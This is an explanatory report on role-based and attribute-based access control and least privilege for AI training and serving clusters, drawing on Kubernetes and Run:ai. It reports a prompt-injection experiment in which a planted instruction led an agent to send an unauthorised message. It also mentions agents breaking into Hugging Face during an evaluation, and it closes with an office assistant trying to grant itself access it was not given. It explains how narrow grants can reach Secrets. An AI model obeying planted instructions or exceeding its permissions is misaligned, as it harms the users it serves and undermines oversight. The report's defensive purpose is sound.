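# Role-based access control and least privilege for AI systems in multi-tenant and geographically distributed environments

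## Least privilege, roles and tenants in an AI system

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a person or program should have only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Role-based access control (RBAC) is a common way to apply the rule. An administrator attaches permissions to named roles, such as "data engineer" or "auditor", and then gives people roles instead of individual permissions. Both ideas are decades older than today's AI systems, which make them harder to apply. Many customers share the same expensive processors, and copies of one model run in several countries. The most valuable asset, the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), is a set of files that anyone with read access can copy.

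### The principle

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of least privilege. It is one of the paper's eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and it holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage an accident or error can cause. Least privilege also helps with audits, because when someone misuses a permission that few programs hold, investigators have few programs to check. The military rule of need-to-know applies the same idea to people. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "principal" for whatever receives an authorisation and can therefore be held accountable for its use. In an AI system, a principal may be a person, a program or an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools).

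Some of the other principles on the list also apply. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that cache earlier answers to save time, because a cached answer becomes outdated when someone's authority changes. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys held by different people, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes. Least common mechanism means sharing as little machinery as possible between users, since information could pass between them through anything they share. A serving cluster for AI models is built to share machinery, so this is probably the principle it conflicts with most.

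They also noticed that to determine whether a given user, O'Hara, can read file X, one must check O'Hara's permissions on X, whether O'Hara can change those permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. The power to grant access is itself a form of access, so an inventory of permissions that omits it will make the system look safer than it is.

### Roles, sessions and the access test

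Least privilege does not specify how an organisation with thousands of people and files should achieve it. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) proposed using roles in companies and civilian government. The usual method there was discretionary access control, under which users decide who else may open the files they control. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that in many organisations employees do not own the information they work with. A hospital, for example, lets a doctor prescribe medicine but not pass that power to a nurse. They therefore argued that access should follow job function, under three rules. A user can act only through an active role, the organisation must have authorised the user for that role, and the role must permit the action. When people join, move or leave, the administrator changes their role memberships rather than the roles themselves.

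Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave the idea a fuller set notation. It has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. Two relations connect them:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R. The pair (u, r) is in UA when user u holds role r.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R. The pair (p, r) is in PA when role r carries permission p.

Both relations are many-to-many. A session belongs to one user, who chooses which of their roles are active in it. A role hierarchy, written ≥, is a partial order on R: if r ≥ r′, then r is the senior role and inherits every permission of r′. Holding a senior role also entitles a user to activate the roles below it. The access test follows:

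*Session s may use permission p if and only if s has an active role r, and there is a role r′ with r ≥ r′ and (p, r′) in PA.*

Every role counts as senior to itself, so the test covers permissions that a role carries directly as well as those it inherits.

Suppose a laboratory has a role called "dataset reader", which permits reading the training data, and a senior role called "training engineer", which inherits that permission and adds permission to overwrite saved models. Mei holds the senior role. When she only needs to read data, she can open a session with just "dataset reader" active, so that a mistyped command can't overwrite a model. Sandhu and colleagues saw this feature as their access-control model's support for least privilege, though in the basic version it depends on users choosing to limit their own sessions. For simplicity, they treated users as human beings, but they noted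 that the concept extends to autonomous agents. In present-day clusters, a program runs under its own service account, which can hold roles just as Mei does.

Separation-of-duty rules stop one person from combining roles that would be dangerous together. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines each rule as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. Under the static version, no user may hold n or more of the roles in rs. For example, an organisation might forbid anyone to hold three of the four roles that make up its purchasing function. Under the dynamic version, a user may hold all the roles in rs but may not have n or more of them active in the same session. A cashier who is also a supervisor must drop the cashier role, and so close the cash drawer, before acting as supervisor.

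The dynamic rule doesn't stop someone from submitting a model for release in one role, dropping that role, and approving the same model in another. Ferraiolo and Kuhn had described a stricter rule in 1992, that nobody may authorise a payment they initiated themselves, and noted that enforcing it requires the system to check the user's identity as well as the role. In a hierarchy, a senior role can also inherit from two roles that should stay separate, so Ferraiolo and colleagues counted inherited membership when they applied the static rule. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards committee adopted the proposal in 2004 as the industry standard INCITS 359.

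None of these mechanisms produces least privilege by itself. Sandhu and colleagues conceded that a security officer can configure RBAC so that it violates the principle. RBAC also does not directly control the order in which someone performs a series of operations. How far a real configuration falls short of least privilege has to be measured.

### Measuring excess privilege

Excess privilege is the share of granted permissions that a principal does not need. If G is the set of permissions it holds and N the part of G that it needs, then

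*excess privilege = (|G| − |N|) / |G|.*

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes a small, real task-management application with five functions that share one database table. All five run under one policy that permits querying, scanning, reading, writing, updating and deleting. Each function needs exactly one of these six permissions, so its excess privilege is 5/6, or 83.3%. The function that lists tasks only needs to scan the table, but an attacker who took it over could delete the records.

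Across 789 applications on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running small functions on demand, developers had granted 538,390 permissions where the code needed 1,896, an excess of 99.65%. This total is a poor guide to a typical application, since only 47.7% of the applications had any excess. Many of the permissions come from wildcards, patterns that grant many actions at once. A single wildcard for Amazon's storage service grants 106. Yeboah-Duako and Datta inferred need by analysing source code without running it, which can miss some real needs, and they partly corrected for this by counting certain unexplained grants as necessary. Their sample consists of general cloud applications, so it shows how developers tend to grant permissions but doesn't provide a rate for AI systems. Still, 88.6% of the applications relied solely on one policy for all their functions, a habit that should worry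 anyone who runs a training cluster.

A plain count also treats every unneeded permission alike. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) weights each one by the harm it could do, in a measure designed for the software that decides which tool calls an AI agent may make. An unneeded call has weight 1 if it is a reversible read that affects only the user, and weight 27 if it is an irreversible action that involves a third party or money. Nine such reads and one irreversible payment have a total weight of 36. A defence's score is the share of that weight it lets through, so lower is better. A defence that blocks only the payment scores 9/36, or 25%, and one that blocks only the reads scores 27/36, or 75%. A plain count would give them 90% and 10%, wrongly ranking the second defence as better.

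Least privilege also has a time dimension. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message, where each step needs one permission. At each step, they count the permissions that are available to the agent but not needed for that step, then add up the counts across all steps.

| How the agent gets its permissions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Unneeded, in total |
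|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | R, C, M | R, C, M | R, C, M | 6 |
| Each when first needed, then kept | R | R, C | R, C, M | 3 |
| Each for its own step only | R | C | M | 0 |

Granting permissions later halves the total but does not reduce the 3 units in each of the first two rows that come from permissions kept after their last use. Over 12 workflows that Yu and colleagues constructed, the averages were 26, 13 and 0. The last is zero by design, because that policy uses an answer key to determine what each step needs. They also had a small language model, Qwen2 7B, run one email task that contained a planted instruction to send a second, unauthorised message. The message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send persisted, and in none of the three where it had expired. One task and one small model are not enough to estimate a rate, but the result shows why the definition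 of least privilege includes a time limit.

### From training data to user

When a company trains a language model and sells access to it, the training data may include customer records, licensed text or medical notes. Data engineers load and clean the data, annotators read samples, and automated pipelines copy it from place to place. The data needs protection from tampering as well as disclosure, because anyone who can write to it can change what the model learns.

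A training job is a program that reads the data and adjusts the weights, usually across many graphics processors (GPUs). Researchers start and stop it, and it runs under a service account. The training code and computing time are worth protecting at this stage, and so are the job's credentials, because anyone who takes over the job gets its permissions.

The training job periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and whatever the job needs to resume after a crash. Once a checkpoint is saved, the model is stored in files that someone could steal. The job has to write and read checkpoints, evaluation programs have to read them, and researchers often want to read them too.

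Model versions that may go into use are listed in a model registry, a catalogue that identifies each version's checkpoint and records who approved it. Release engineers write to the registry and deployment programs read from it. Its integrity matters at least as much as its secrecy, because anyone who can swap one entry for another can choose which model customers get.

The serving engine loads the approved weights into GPU memory and answers requests from many users at once. Its service account needs read access to one version of the model and no write access. The same machines hold the weights, the customers' prompts and often a prompt cache, which stores intermediate results so that the engine can reuse them when a new prompt begins like an earlier one.

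Users and the AI agents that act for them are at the far end. They send prompts and receive answers, and never need access to the weights. Each customer's prompts, documents and outputs need protection from other customers and from any staff who can read the logs.

Cluster administrators can often reach the disks and memory that all of these stages depend on, as can the cloud provider's staff if the company rents its machines. A chart of roles for training and serving may not include them.

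### Tenants, and what they can reach without asking

A tenant is a customer, team or organisation that shares infrastructure with others but must be kept separate from them. Much of the vocabulary comes from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a cluster of machines. *Multi-tenancy*, a page in the Kubernetes 1.34 documentation, describes two common cases: teams inside one organisation, who often have direct access to the cluster and some trust in each other, and a software vendor's customers, who never see the cluster.

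Multi-tenancy is soft when the tenants trust each other, as research groups sharing GPUs in one laboratory usually do. It is hard when tenants may attack each other, as when a cloud company rents GPUs to rival laboratories. The Kubernetes developers caution that the terms describe a spectrum and that no single definition suits everyone.

How well permissions alone can separate tenants depends on how hard the case is. Access rules limit what a principal may request, but isolation is needed to limit what it can reach without going through the permission system. In Kubernetes, RBAC can confine a tenant's people and service accounts to a namespace, a named division of the cluster, so that the system refuses their requests to read another tenant's settings. By default, however, every running program in the cluster can open a network connection to every other, and the traffic is unencrypted. The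 programs also run in containers, and containers on the same machine share its operating system kernel. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can break out of its container and reach other tenants' files without any permission check.

Operators can block network traffic between tenants, run each program in its own virtual machine, or reserve whole machines for a single tenant. Tenants on reserved machines still share some management software, and the Kubernetes developers warn that a skilled attacker could use it to move from one machine to another. Operators can isolate tenants further by giving each one a separate cluster, possibly on separate hardware, but this costs more and takes more work to administer. Isolation also depends on access rules, because a tenant with permission to edit another tenant's settings could switch off the network barriers.

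AI serving can also leak information indirectly. If tenants share a prompt cache, one tenant might learn something about a competitor's prompts from how quickly the engine answers, even without permission to read them. A leak through an indirect signal such as response time is called a side channel. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against shared mechanisms because they can create this kind of path between users.

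### Four views of where protection should come from

Supporters of role-based access control would give each stage of training and serving its own narrow role, mostly using the permissions Kubernetes already provides. They value being able to check who has which permissions before anything goes wrong.

Others consider any standing role too coarse, particularly for agents whose access needs change from step to step. They favor attribute-based access control (ABAC), which decides each request as it arrives by applying rules to facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances.

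Advocates of separate hardware think that what tenants physically share matters more than what the permission system lets them request. They would give each tenant its own machines, or at least its own hardware partition of a GPU.

Supporters of the remaining view want protection even against people whom ordinary permissions barely restrain, namely insiders with administrator rights and the cloud operator's staff. Such protections include two-person approval for access to the weights and confidential computing, which runs code in a hardware-protected area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it.

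## The case for roles scoped to each stage of training and serving

Supporters of roles argue that the work at each stage changes little. A laboratory may launch thousands of training runs in a year and lose many of its researchers, but training jobs still read data and write checkpoints, and evaluation jobs still read checkpoints and write scores. If each stage has one role, the list of roles is short enough for an auditor to check the reason for every permission before anything goes wrong. This is harder when access depends on the circumstances of each request, because many of those circumstances haven't arisen yet.

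Supporters also argue that when roles fail, it is usually because someone granted them too broadly. The study of AWS Lambda applications gives this some support. Yeboah-Duako and Datta estimated that applications with a single policy for all their functions could drop about 74% of their permissions, while those with a separate policy for each function could still drop about 41%. Applications in the first group held 739 permissions on average, and those in the second held 23. However, the second group had only 52 applications, compared with 699 in the first, and developers who write separate policies are probably more careful in other ways too.

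### How Kubernetes decides a request

Every request to read or change an object in a Kubernetes cluster goes to one program, the API server. The objects include pods (a pod is one or more containers that run together, and the smallest thing Kubernetes runs), jobs, and Secrets, which hold passwords and keys. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* sets out the rules the server follows. For an evaluation job, they work like this:

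1. An administrator creates a namespace called "evaluation" and, inside it, a service account called "evaluator".
2. The administrator writes a Role in that namespace. A Role is a list of rules, each of which pairs verbs, such as get, list and create, with types of object, such as pods.
3. The account still can do almost nothing, because a Role has no effect until a RoleBinding connects it to someone. The administrator creates a binding that names both the Role and the account.
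4. A pod running as "evaluator" asks for a list of the pods in its namespace. The server finds a binding that names the account and a rule that covers the request, so it answers.
5. The same pod asks for a list of the pods in the "training" namespace. No binding there names the account, and the server refuses.

Two other kinds of object work more widely. A ClusterRole is a list of rules that belongs to no namespace, and a ClusterRoleBinding grants a ClusterRole everywhere in the cluster. An administrator can also use an ordinary RoleBinding to grant a ClusterRole in one namespace only. This combination keeps the list of roles short. An organisation can define "job runner" once and bind it separately in 20 namespaces, and each binding reaches only its own. The test the server applies is:

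*Principal p may apply verb v to objects of type t in namespace n if and only if some binding that applies in n names p, or a group p belongs to, and refers to a role with a rule that covers v and t.*

The rules can grant permissions but not deny them, which makes auditing simple. To find out what an account can do, an auditor collects the bindings that name it or its groups and takes the union of their rules. But an administrator who wants to allow everything except Secrets has to list everything else, and a colleague can later undo the omission with one more binding. The administrator also can't make an exception for one member of a group. Some older clusters run an attribute-based policy file alongside RBAC during a migration, and these allow any request that either system allows.

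Kubernetes has no equivalent of the sessions in the model by Sandhu and colleagues. In that model, Mei could leave her stronger role inactive when she only needed to read data, but in Kubernetes all of a user's role bindings apply to every request. As a partial substitute, Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* suggests giving administrators a weak account with the right to impersonate a stronger one, which at least prevents accidents.

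Saltzer and Schroeder used the example of O'Hara to show that the power to grant access is itself a form of access, and that problem has a better solution here. Users need the special verb "escalate" to create a role with permissions they lack, and "bind" to bind such a role to anyone. To change which role a binding refers to, they have to delete the binding and create another. An administrator can therefore let a team leader decide who belongs to a role without letting the leader change what the role permits.

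An auditor who reads only the bindings will miss some access. Members of the built-in group system:masters skip every RBAC check, so deleting bindings doesn't remove their access. Bindings can also remain after a user is deleted. If someone then creates an account with the same name, it inherits the deleted user's permissions, which is one reason Kubernetes recommends periodic reviews.

### Platform owners and their tenants

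Kubernetes RBAC covers one cluster, but a company that rents out GPUs may run many. Run:ai, NVIDIA's software for sharing GPUs among teams and customers, adds its own roles on top. According to NVIDIA's *Authentication and Authorization*, every access rule in Run:ai has the form "subject is a role in a scope". The subject is a user, group or service account, and the scope is a project, a department, a cluster or all the clusters in an account. One rule can therefore grant access on every cluster in an account, which would take a separate binding on each cluster with Kubernetes RBAC alone.

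In the multi-tenant version that NVIDIA's *Overview* describes, the platform's owner creates tenants for its customers, provides their clusters and installs the software. Each tenant's system administrator sets up logins and access rules, and its AI practitioners submit and monitor jobs. NVIDIA recommends namespaces only for teams that trust each other, and gives each outside organisation its own cluster.

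Roles consist of permission sets, which are bundles of related permissions. The "MLOps" role, an example in NVIDIA's *Roles*, is close to what supporters of stage-scoped roles want for serving. It has full control over inference workloads and their templates, but can only read information about data, storage, machines and clusters. A permission set can be broader than its name suggests. The one for editing workspaces also gives read access to nine other types of resource, including projects and storage.

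According to NVIDIA's *Access Rules*, the platform blocks or restricts any attempt to assign a role broader than the assigner's own, so tenants can't easily promote themselves. However, an access rule at system scope applies in every customer's tenant, so the owner's few accounts that can create such rules probably deserve more scrutiny than all the tenants' roles together.

Part of Run:ai's design also makes narrow roles harder to enforce. A custom role that needs direct access to the Kubernetes cluster must take its cluster permissions from one of NVIDIA's predefined roles. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, these permissions also apply when people use Kubernetes' own tools. A customer could therefore narrow a role in Run:ai and still leave its holders with wider access through the Kubernetes command line.

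NVIDIA is also reducing the number of predefined roles. An updated list in NVIDIA's *Roles* marks "L1 researcher", "L2 researcher" and "ML engineer" as legacy roles and suggests replacing them with a single "AI practitioner" role. Customers who want researchers and engineers to have different permissions can build custom roles, but only through Run:ai's API. Supporters of roles want them to be both few and narrow, but NVIDIA had to choose between the two and chose to have fewer roles.

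### A fine-tuning pipeline before and after the split

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on its customer support records, meaning that it continues the training of an existing model on this smaller set of data. The pipeline has five stages and five places to store things. The existing model is already among the checkpoints. When a release engineer approves a new version, an approval program copies its checkpoint into the model registry, and the serving engine loads the copy. The stages need these permissions:

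| Stage | Customer records | Prepared data | Checkpoints | Evaluation results | Model registry | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | read | write | none | none | none | 2 |
| Training | none | read | read, write | none | none | 3 |
| Evaluation | none | read | read | write | none | 3 |
| Registry approval | none | none | read | read | write | 3 |
| Serving | none | none | none | none | read | 1 |

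At first, all five stages run under one shared service account. Between them, the stages need to read all five stores and write to every store except the customer records, so the account holds nine permissions. An auditor who treats the whole pipeline as one principal will find that it needs all nine, so its excess privilege, as measured in the previous section, is zero.

The result changes when the auditor counts each stage separately, because every stage runs with all nine permissions. The serving engine needs one of them, so its excess is 8/9, or 88.9%. For training, evaluation and approval it is 6/9, or 66.7%, and for data preparation 7/9, or 77.8%. Across the five stages,

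*excess privilege before the split = (5 × 9 − 12) / (5 × 9) = 33/45 = 73.3%.*

The company then gives each stage its own service account with only the permissions in its row. The stages now hold only the 12 permissions they need, so the excess falls to zero.

The change matters most for the serving engine, which takes input from the public. Before the split, an attacker who took over the engine could have read the customer records and replaced the model in the registry, but now the attacker can read only one approved model. The evaluation job can no longer alter the checkpoint it is testing, and the training job can't write its own test results or approve its own output. If people approve the models, a static separation-of-duty rule can also stop anyone from holding both the training role and the approval role.

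Zero excess is a modest result here, because the grants and the needs come from the same table. The evaluation job needs only the test questions, but its permission covers all the prepared data. The company could put the test questions in a separate store and divide the data further by customer and region, but this would multiply the number of roles, which is the main complaint of people who prefer to decide access request by request. Four of the five stages can still read a full set of model weights because they need to, so roles can limit how many programs are able to copy the model but can't reduce that number to zero.

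The table also doesn't show that the company has to keep two sets of permissions consistent. Kubernetes RBAC governs requests to the API server, but a program that reads a file from cloud storage usually doesn't go through that server. The storage system decides whether to allow the read, based on the service account's identity or on a key that the program got from a Secret. An attacker who can act as a service account or read its Secrets therefore gets the storage permissions as well.

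### How a narrow grant can reach far

In Kubernetes, permission to create workloads in a namespace usually brings access to its Secrets and to everything its service accounts can do, because a new workload can attach any Secret and run under any service account there. The Kubernetes documentation warns that this access is granted implicitly. Administrators easily miss it because the role doesn't mention Secrets.

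Permission to start workloads can undo the split in the fine-tuning pipeline. Suppose the company keeps all five service accounts in one namespace and lets the training account start workloads, so that a large run can add more workers. The training account is directly assigned only the four permissions it needs, but it can start a workload as any of the other accounts. It can therefore reach all nine storage permissions as well as the one for starting workloads. Measured by what it can reach, its excess is (10 − 4)/10, or 60%. The excess returns to zero if training has its own namespace with no other stage's accounts or Secrets.

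Other permissions are wider than they look. In Kubernetes, anyone with permission to list Secrets can read their contents as well as their names. A wildcard covers types of object that don't exist yet, so installing an extension can widen a role that nobody has edited. Holders of the default "edit" role can't view or change roles, but they can read Secrets and run pods as any service account in the namespace. The weaker "view" role excludes Secrets because the credentials in them would let a reader act as those accounts.

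Hewlett Packard Enterprise's AI platform is an example. In *Simplifying permission management using Kubernetes ClusterRole aggregation in HPE Private Cloud AI*, Jia (2026) explains that the platform gives each user a notebook, an environment for writing and running code, in a personal namespace. Every notebook's service account has the same shared role. When Jia tried to list the Secrets from a notebook, the server refused the request. Jia later started a new workload from the notebook. The two permissions Jia had added by then don't cover starting workloads, so the shared role apparently allowed it. If so, a user who couldn't list the Secrets might still have been able to read them through a new workload.

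Jia wanted to give one user more access without widening the role that everyone shares, and used aggregation, in which Kubernetes builds a role by merging smaller ones that carry a given label. Small roles are easier to read and reuse, but whenever someone adds that label to another one, the merged role grows for everyone who holds it. One of Jia's two small roles, for running commands inside containers, uses a wildcard for its verbs.

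Software that a cluster's owner installs can also weaken the boundary between namespaces. Operators, for example, are add-on programs that manage applications and often hold permissions across a cluster. In *Breaking the Bulkhead*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 2,268 operators and judged more than 14% potentially vulnerable to misuse by someone with rights in only one namespace.

Supporters of roles can reply that operators should draw the boundaries properly. The Kubernetes documentation advises operators to regard boundaries inside a namespace as weak and to use separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust. According to its guidance on multi-tenancy, an overly broad grant is a likely sign that a namespace should be divided. The pipeline therefore needs five namespaces as well as five roles.

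This reply seems right, but part of the remedy lies outside RBAC, which can't express a rule such as "this workload may use this Secret and no other". In *KubeKeeper*, Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis enforced such a rule by encrypting every Secret and giving the key only to pods that the Secret's configuration authorises. A program with too many permissions can still fetch the Secret, but only in encrypted form. They report that this protected Secrets against every excessive permission they had identified and did not slow running applications.

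### How much permission goes unused

The most careful measurements of excess permissions compare what a program may do with what its code does. Two academic teams have done this for Kubernetes applications. *EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 108 third-party applications from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and related projects, and found that 50 had excess permissions an attacker could exploit. Of the tool's reports, 94.6% were correct. Rostamipoor and colleagues scanned the configuration files of 498 applications and found that 202, or 41%, had excess permissions that could expose Secrets. Of those 202, 84% had direct access to Secrets and 79% had indirect access through control over which workloads run and where.

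Both studies sampled published software with its default settings. Operators may tighten or loosen those settings before installing an application, so neither study shows what share of running clusters has the problem. The applications also have no particular connection to AI.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that the median application in their sample held 9 permissions and needed 1, so excess permissions aren't confined to a few extreme cases. Each permission also has a target, which a count of permissions leaves out. An application that needs only to read files could hold only that permission and still be able to read every file the company has. Of the 789 applications, 630 used wildcards for targets, and in 354 at least one grant covered every resource in the account.

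They also checked whether the permissions they had marked as unneeded really were, by removing them from the policies of five applications and running the functions again. In an emulator of Amazon's cloud, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before. On the real service, 21 did, and deployment problems blocked nearly all the rest. Only one failure came from a permission that the analysis had wrongly removed. The test was small, but it suggests that developers could remove much of the excess without breaking much.

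Companies that sell access-control products have much larger samples, drawn from usage records. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million users and 3.6 billion permissions, about 1,500 per user, and found that people used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Oso sells tools for controlling agents' permissions and did the work with Cyera, another security company. The data come from business applications rather than clusters. Microsoft's older *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that 1% of granted cloud permissions were in use.

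However, people may need permissions they rarely use. An engineer may restore a database from backup once in two years, and a 90-day record will count that permission as unused. The studies of source code have the opposite weakness, because they count a permission as needed if the code could ever use it, even if it never does. The true figure probably lies between the two, and both point to a large excess of permissions.

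Headline percentages vary partly because the companies count different things. *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible* (2025) reports that Palo Alto Networks researchers found excessive permissions in 99% of cloud users, roles, services and resources, whereas Yeboah-Duako and Datta found some excess in just under half of their applications. An identity with one unneeded permission counts in full towards either total. For Kubernetes clusters, Palo Alto Networks says only that it is "safe to assume" similar numbers.

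In managed AI services, a cloud company runs the training and serving software and often supplies default roles. There is little direct evidence about these defaults, and the closest published figures describe the roles that customers have in place. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 18% of organisations had overprivileged roles that Amazon's AI services could take on. It also reports that 73% of the roles for SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and training models, were inactive, as were 70% of the roles for agents on Bedrock, its service for using existing models. Tenable drew these numbers from its own monitoring product and doesn't give the number of organisations in its summary. Customers should be able to delete inactive roles with very little disruption.

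Ready-made policies carry a further risk because the customer doesn't control them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021 Amazon accidentally changed a policy for its support staff to let them read stored files, when it was meant to show them only descriptive information. A customer who had already reviewed that policy would have had to review it again.

### Machine identities and agents

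Surveys show that programs now hold many more identities than people do, but the reported ratios vary widely. Palo Alto Networks (2026) reports 109 machine identities for each human one. Veza, another security company, counted 17, including service accounts, keys, tokens and certificates, and an older Microsoft report gave 10. The ratio depends heavily on whether a company counts each short-lived key as an identity, so these figures are weak evidence of a trend. More usefully, Veza found that 0.01% of machine identities controlled 80% of all cloud permissions. If that is roughly right, an auditor with limited time should start with those few identities.

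Machine identities also seem to have excess permissions more often than human ones. Tenable classed 52% of machine identities as having critical excess permissions, compared with 37% of human identities. This fits the argument for stage-scoped roles, since a program's needs are easier to specify than a person's and its excess permissions should therefore be easier to avoid.

Unused permissions are more worrying when an agent holds them. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) warns that an agent with an employee's permissions also gets the ones the employee never uses. People ignore most of their permissions, out of habit or for lack of time, but an agent might not. An agent may also exceed its permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR later examined their behaviour in *Brief independent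 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

### Whether excess privilege causes incidents

The most quoted evidence that least privilege reduces incidents comes from Teleport, a company that sells access-control software. Its *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) covered 205 security leaders and platform engineers, who worked in the US according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Among organisations with over-privileged AI systems, 76% had had an incident, compared with 17% of those with least-privilege access. Teleport concludes that least privilege can reduce incidents by up to 4.5 times.

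The survey can't support that conclusion. Each respondent described both their organisation's permissions and its incidents, and someone who has just dealt with an incident has good reason to decide the permissions were too broad. Organisations that use more AI systems have more opportunities for both excess permissions and incidents, even if neither causes the other. The survey's definition of "AI" also included compliance automation and chat-based operations tools, as well as agents.

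In the same survey, 72% of organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had had an incident, compared with 33% of the others. This is probably because confident organisations deploy more, or deploy sooner, and not because confidence itself causes incidents, as Teleport's reasoning would imply. Those differences in deployment would also affect the figures on privilege, which makes it hard to read them causally.

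The incident rate may also be the wrong measure, because least privilege is mainly meant to limit damage. In the fine-tuning example, the split reduces how much an attacker gets by breaking into the serving engine, but it doesn't make the engine harder to break into. A survey that counts incidents without measuring how far they spread could miss most of the benefit, or credit least privilege with a benefit that came from something else.

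The measurements of unused permissions don't settle the matter either, because they don't measure harm. The planted-message experiment by Yu and colleagues isolates a cause, but on a very small scale. Reports on real incidents would help if investigators recorded which permissions the intruder used and whether the compromised program had needed them. A company that narrows its roles one cluster at a time could learn more by having testers attack both the changed and unchanged clusters and comparing how far they get.

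## The case for deciding access request by request

A role gives its holder the same permissions whatever they are used for. Supporters of attribute-based access control (ABAC) see this as a weakness, because the safety of a request depends on the task, the data, the place and the time as well as the person's job. They want every access decision to take all of these into account. For example, a training engineer may need a customer's records for a run that the customer ordered, but shouldn't be able to open them after the contract ends or copy them to a region the customer has ruled out.

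### How roles multiply

Suppose an AI company has six job functions, 40 tenants, three regions and two classes of data, ordinary and sensitive. If every combination becomes a role, the company needs

*6 × 40 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 roles.*

One more tenant adds 36 roles, and a fourth region adds 480. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) lists this "role explosion" among the main weaknesses of role-based control. An attribute-based system needs only the six roles and three attributes (tenant, region and data class), and a new tenant adds one value to the tenant attribute.

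Supporters of roles can reply that a role doesn't have to name the tenant, because Kubernetes lets an administrator bind one role in many namespaces. The company could write six roles and create 240 namespaces, one for each combination of tenant, region and data class. It might still need up to 1,440 bindings, but a script can generate them, and an auditor has only six lists of permissions to read.

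This answers the part of the objection about arithmetic, but not the rest. A binding determines where a role applies, but it can't make access depend on whether a support ticket is still open or whether the requester's laptop has its security updates. An administrator could add and delete bindings by hand as these facts change, but an attribute-based system accounts for the changes automatically.

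### Attributes, relationships and time limits

An ABAC rule for this company might read:

*Principal p may read dataset d at time t if and only if p's role permits reading datasets, tenant(p) = tenant(d), region(p) = region(d), p has clearance for class(d), and p has an open task that uses d at time t.*

The rule compares the requester's tenant with the data's tenant without naming either, so one sentence covers all 40 tenants. Its last condition ends access when the task closes, without anyone having to edit a role.

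Relationship-based access control instead bases each decision on how the requester and the resource are connected. The system stores facts such as "Mei is a member of the vision team", "the vision team owns project 7" and "checkpoint 31 belongs to project 7". Under a rule that members of a team may read the checkpoints of its projects, the system follows these links from Mei to the file. If she leaves the team, deleting one link ends her access to every checkpoint she could reach through it. Rules can also combine relationships, for example to admit everyone on the team except contractors, which Kubernetes roles can't do. The method suits shared files and nested projects, where access depends mostly on ownership. It is less suited to rules about the time of day or the state of a machine, and long chains of links require more checks per request.

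Either method can work with just-in-time access, in which a principal gets a permission only when a task requires it and loses it when the task ends or a deadline passes. Yu and colleagues used an answer key to tell when each permission was needed, but a real system needs another source for that information. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on AI agent identity, notes that just-in-time access is still far from universal.

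A time limit on the permission also achieves little if the credential stays valid longer. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, gives an example in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent may hold a short-lived token and, in the same environment, a refresh token that can obtain new ones, so anyone who steals the refresh token has long-lived access.

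### One request, step by step

Attribute-based systems usually separate the program that decides from the program that enforces. Suppose an agent is evaluating a model for one tenant in the company's European region and needs a set of test questions:

1. The agent asks the storage service for the file. Its token identifies both the agent and the engineer who started it.
2. A policy enforcement point, here a gateway in front of the storage, holds the request. It checks that the token is genuine and sends the details to a policy decision point.
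3. The decision point looks up the facts it lacks. It gets the file's tenant, region and data class from a catalogue, and the state of the task from the ticket system.
4. It applies the rule. All the conditions hold, so it returns "allow".
5. The gateway releases the file and logs the decision along with the facts behind it.
6. The engineer closes the task. When the agent asks for the file again, the decision point finds no open task, and the gateway refuses.

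This division lets a company write a rule once and enforce it in front of many systems, as long as no request can go around the gateways. AuthZEN, a specification that NIST mentions, standardises the messages between the two points, so a company could buy each point from a different supplier.

With agents, the enforcement point can sit in front of every tool. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend this in guidance that Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises. They say the most critical design pattern for agent security is to refuse any tool call that no rule allows. To make these decisions, they suggest the policy engines Cedar, which AWS developed, and Open Policy Agent.

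### Agents and the confused deputy

The argument for narrow roles assumes that the work at each stage changes little. This is true of a training job, but an agent may choose different steps each time it runs. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

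Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes such a case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an office assistant that was supposed to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this.

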